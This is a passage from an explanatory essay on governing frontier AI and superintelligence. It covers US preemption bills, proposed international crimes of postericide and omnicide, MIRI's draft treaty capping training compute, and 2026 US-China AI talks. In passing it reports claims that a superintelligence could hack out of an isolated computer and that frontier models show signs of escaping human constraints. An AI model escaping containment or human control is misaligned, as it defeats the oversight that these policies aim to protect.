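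Several bills in Congress would give the federal government a larger role. Besides the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, they include the Stop Rogue AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The FRONTIER Act could become the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). The Senate draft with the blocking power would also override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

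OpenAI has taken a different approach since the states began to copy one another. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company supports the three laws as the basis of a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". After the July intrusion, OpenAI publicly backed SB 53 again. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. The objection has some force against licensing but little against SB 53, because SB 53 doesn't require start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue to write a framework, and its fines apply only to large developers.

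A federal regulator would have advantages over the states because it could use classified information, hire specialists that a state agency could not afford, and deal with foreign governments. All three state laws already let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois accepts such a rule only if the federal system also requires independent audits.

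The exchange is bad for safety if Congress removes the state duties before anything comparable replaces them. A three-year override starting in 2027 would last until 2030, well after the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

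## Treaties and international crimes

A ban on superintelligence in one country leaves every other country free to build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A hidden laboratory could also catch up, even in a country that forbids the research. Magata therefore wants worldwide rules, and the Sanders bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements.

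### A shared project under the United Nations

In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2016), Castel and Castel made an early attempt to say what international law could do about superintelligence. They expected a ban to fail because the United States, China and Russia would want the economic advantage and because, judging from history, blocking research does not stop a technology.

They proposed instead that all members of the United Nations develop superintelligence together, as groups of countries had built the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider. Superintelligence would be the "common heritage of mankind", a status that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives to the deep seabed. No state or company could own it, and an international authority would license organisations to work on it for peaceful purposes. Programmers would build into it norms from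 human-rights treaties and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people.

An authority that licenses developers must also find and stop the unlicensed ones, so this plan needs much the same inspections as a ban. The seabed is also a discouraging precedent, because countries share a resource less readily when they expect large profits from it. The United States never joined the convention, largely because of its seabed rules, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law.

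A joint project would reduce the pressure to race, but it could still build something that its members could not control. Castel and Castel think a superintelligence could hack its way out of an isolated computer, and nobody knows how to make a system reliably keep the values its programmers choose.

### Postericide and omnicide

Two proposals would instead create new crimes under international law. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, proposes a crime of postericide, defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". The philosopher Émile Torres proposes a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Torres argues that omnicide differs from both genocide and crimes against humanity, and that a convention is urgent because new technologies could let small groups as well as states cause human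 extinction.

| | Postericide | Omnicide |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty act | Conduct of a kind that creates or worsens an "extinction mechanism" | Destroying humanity |
| Guilty mind | Intention or recklessness | Intention |
| Must the harm occur? | No | Yes, so in practice a court could try only attempts and preparations |
| Likely offenders | Leaders of states, companies and other groups | States, groups or individuals |
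| A developer who sincerely hopes for a good outcome | Guilty only if she knowingly took an unjustified risk | Not guilty |

An extinction mechanism is a process that would wipe out humankind if it continued, either by killing people quickly or by leading to a single fatal event. McKinnon concentrates on *near* extinction because people would still be alive to suffer it. They would lose what she calls human security, meaning reliable protection from violence, hunger and disease, now and in the future. This focus means the crime has victims of a familiar kind, and it avoids the philosophical question of why having no more people would be bad.

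It also makes postericide narrower than the interest Magata wants to protect, because billions of healthy people living under a machine's control would not be near extinction.

McKinnon wrote mainly about the climate. Her examples are a president who wrecks the Paris Agreement and a fossil-fuel company whose cooling technology suddenly stops working. She puts AI in a second category of dangers, for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory. The lack of evidence matters because she borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue for when people may act without a precise probability. The possible loss must be massive, prevention must not cost too much, and the danger must be significantly likely, through a mechanism that is well understood and whose conditions are building up. A prosecutor could cite METR's measurements to show that AI is speeding up AI research, but would find it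 much harder to show that anyone understands how this would lead to extinction.

### The developer who means well

The crime of omnicide would cover a cult that trained an AI to kill everyone, but no known frontier developer, because none of them wants extinction. A chief executive who expects a cure for cancer and accepts some risk of disaster does not intend the disaster.

An AI developer could be guilty of postericide if she knew about the risk. Scher and colleagues quote several technology leaders whose statements a prosecutor could use as evidence of such knowledge. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" between 10% and 25%. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

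These statements would not be enough for a conviction. On McKinnon's account, a reckless person is aware that the danger is impermissible and of the reasons not to impose it, so a developer who sincerely saw no danger would not be reckless. A developer who did see the danger could reply that somebody else would build the system anyway, and less carefully. Elon Musk has justified his own involvement with the first part of that argument, that somebody else would build it. If the court accepted the argument, nearly every developer could use it, since each has competitors.

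### The limits of the International Criminal Court

The obvious court for either crime is the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It cannot try a company or an AI system. McKinnon expects groups to commit most postericide, so a prosecutor would have to connect a particular executive or official to what the organisation did. Prosecutors already do this with generals and ministers, though a laboratory may divide decisions among many more people.

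State consent is a bigger obstacle. The United States, China and Russia are not members of the International Criminal Court, which can normally act only if the accused is a national of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. Britain is a member, so the court could in principle reach Google DeepMind's staff in London, but not an American working for OpenAI in San Francisco. The UN Security Council can refer cases involving non-members, but all three countries can veto a referral.

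The definition of postericide may make this worse because it does not require harm. This lets a prosecutor act in time, but it also confines the crime to the place where the developer works. ICC judges have accepted jurisdiction when only part of a crime happened in a member state. If postericide required harm, extinction would place part of the crime in every member state.

The mental threshold is high too. The court normally requires that a defendant meant to cause the result or was virtually certain it would follow, and a 25% chance is far below virtual certainty. The states that negotiated the court's statute rejected recklessness as a standard in almost all situations, and McKinnon acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. She also accepts that postericide might weaken an already fragile system or encourage powerful people to hide what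 they are doing.

The campaign to criminalise ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, suggests how long reform could take. The lawyer Richard Falk drafted a convention in 1973, and an attempt to include peacetime environmental damage in an international criminal code failed in the 1990s. In 2021 a panel of experts proposed a definition for the ICC that required knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe damage, a lower threshold than virtual certainty. Critics warned that a company might escape conviction by claiming it thought its tree planting would make up for the damage, and that judges might think the threshold unfair to defendants and interpret it narrowly. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the crime to the court's members in 2024.

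AI would raise both problems again. A developer could cite its published safety framework as proof that it expected no catastrophe, and countries that disagree about acceptable risk would have to agree on what counts as reckless. Ecocide is also easier to document, because people can photograph a poisoned river. National law has moved faster on ecocide, which Belgium included in its new criminal code in 2024. A country could likewise make postericide a crime under its own law, although that law would apply mainly to its own laboratories.

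### A treaty that counts chips

A treaty can place duties on governments before anyone commits a crime. Castel and Castel doubted that inspectors could police autonomous weapons, because almost any engineer with a personal computer might work on them in secret. Frontier AI, however, has turned out to need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft based on this idea, and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The more detailed draft by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft begins as an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries would then join. It limits the number of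 operations used to train a model:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must hand over their code, data and an estimate of the computing involved. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and can watch it and pause it.
- Above 10^24, the treaty bans training. It also bans further training of an existing model above 10^23.

The ban would apply from a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, low enough to rule out a training run as large as GPT-4's. People could keep using existing models, and an international technical body could approve exceptions for narrow purposes such as medicine.

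To enforce these limits, countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Suppose somebody kept exactly that many at home and each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half its theoretical maximum at low precision. Reaching the banned level would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

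or about two years. The same chips would pass the lower threshold in a week, so small violations would be easy to hide and large ones slow.

That protection weakens as algorithms improve, just as the Sanders bill's threshold would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was. Work that takes 16 chips would then take fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of a chip after four, which is about the power of a good home computer. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

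The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to train a model across scattered computers. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence reports. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

This estimate is from 2025 and is probably the most outdated part of the plan. If AI does much of the research, a small hidden team can achieve more, and inspectors learn less from watching the experts. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments must control how people use models as well as how they train them. Their draft does not control use, though METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it may already need to.

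### Finding violators, and stopping them

Inspectors would start with the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines TSMC uses. Tracking new chips is therefore fairly practical. Finding chips already sold is harder and would require sales records, data on power consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

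According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country accused of a violation would have five days to respond. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. The council would act by unanimous consent, so either founder could apparently block a finding against itself. If so, the agreement would hold between them only as long as each feared what the other would do if it collapsed.

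A country that wanted to leave the proposed agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the other members made sure it could not build superintelligence after leaving. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The most controversial article allows cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence, including those of countries that never signed. Except in an emergency, governments would have to try other measures first. They would also have to limit the damage, explain their actions publicly and stop once the project stopped. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that agreed procedures give them alternatives.

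But a treaty between two countries cannot remove a third country's rights. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it prevails over other treaties. MIRI cites the Charter's rules on collective action as a precedent, but those rules leave the decision to the Council rather than to individual governments. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent. The article might deter a small state, but it seems very unlikely that anyone would use it against a large one.

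### Is the price too high?

Scher and colleagues admit that under their plan countries would give up useful technology, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. They think the halt might last for decades, because it should end only when researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and governments can manage other dangers, such as misuse.

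They justify this by claiming that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. The survey they cite only partly supports that figure, since 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and most put it lower. A much smaller chance could still justify expensive precautions, but perhaps not a ban on whole areas of research.

The plan could also help authoritarian governments, since it puts AI in a few state-monitored facilities and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that a company with an obedient superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people more power than any government has now. That comparison is fair for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but other people would be accepting actual surveillance to prevent a dictatorship they consider hypothetical.

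Some people, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, prefer resilience. Some proponents of a treaty respond that certain attacks are much cheaper than the defences against them, with biological weapons as a possible example, and that defences can arrive too late even when they eventually work. This is persuasive for particular weapons, but better defences would be worth having with or without a treaty.

The most obvious objection is that no government wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede this and propose working toward one in steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs. They would wait until after these steps to negotiate limits that each could check.

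### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By December 2026 the two governments had taken a small part of the second step. They published their commitments after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical. Both set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither defines an incident or specifies what a government must report, so it is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about something like the Hugging Face intrusion.

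The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses "AI". The American name makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not report that Trump agreed. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

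The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about its best-known result, an agreement between the leaders on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In the first, humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, they must take part in launching any "major military operation", which would leave smaller attacks to machines. Xinhua's report does not mention the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

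| Date in 2026 | What was agreed or said | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September 25–26 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| November 19 | AI should always remain under human control | Written Chinese account of Xi's words |
| November 20 | Humans should take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's spoken account |

None of this limits what either country may build. Even a binding rule about weapons would not stop a company from training a superintelligence for civilian use.

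Concern is also apparent outside the summits. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The journal has some authority as a Party voice, but an essay does not commit the government to anything. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on September 23, the day Sanders unveiled his full bill, technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act. The Security Council could make rules that bind every member state, but the American veto makes this very unlikely while Trump opposes global regulation.

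Competition continues alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. MIRI's draft treaty would use export controls mainly against countries that refuse to join, but the United States now uses them against China, whose cooperation such a treaty needs most.

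Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A promise to tell each other about large training runs would be the next modest step in MIRI's sequence. Each side could partly check that the other was keeping this promise by monitoring how much power the other's data centres use.
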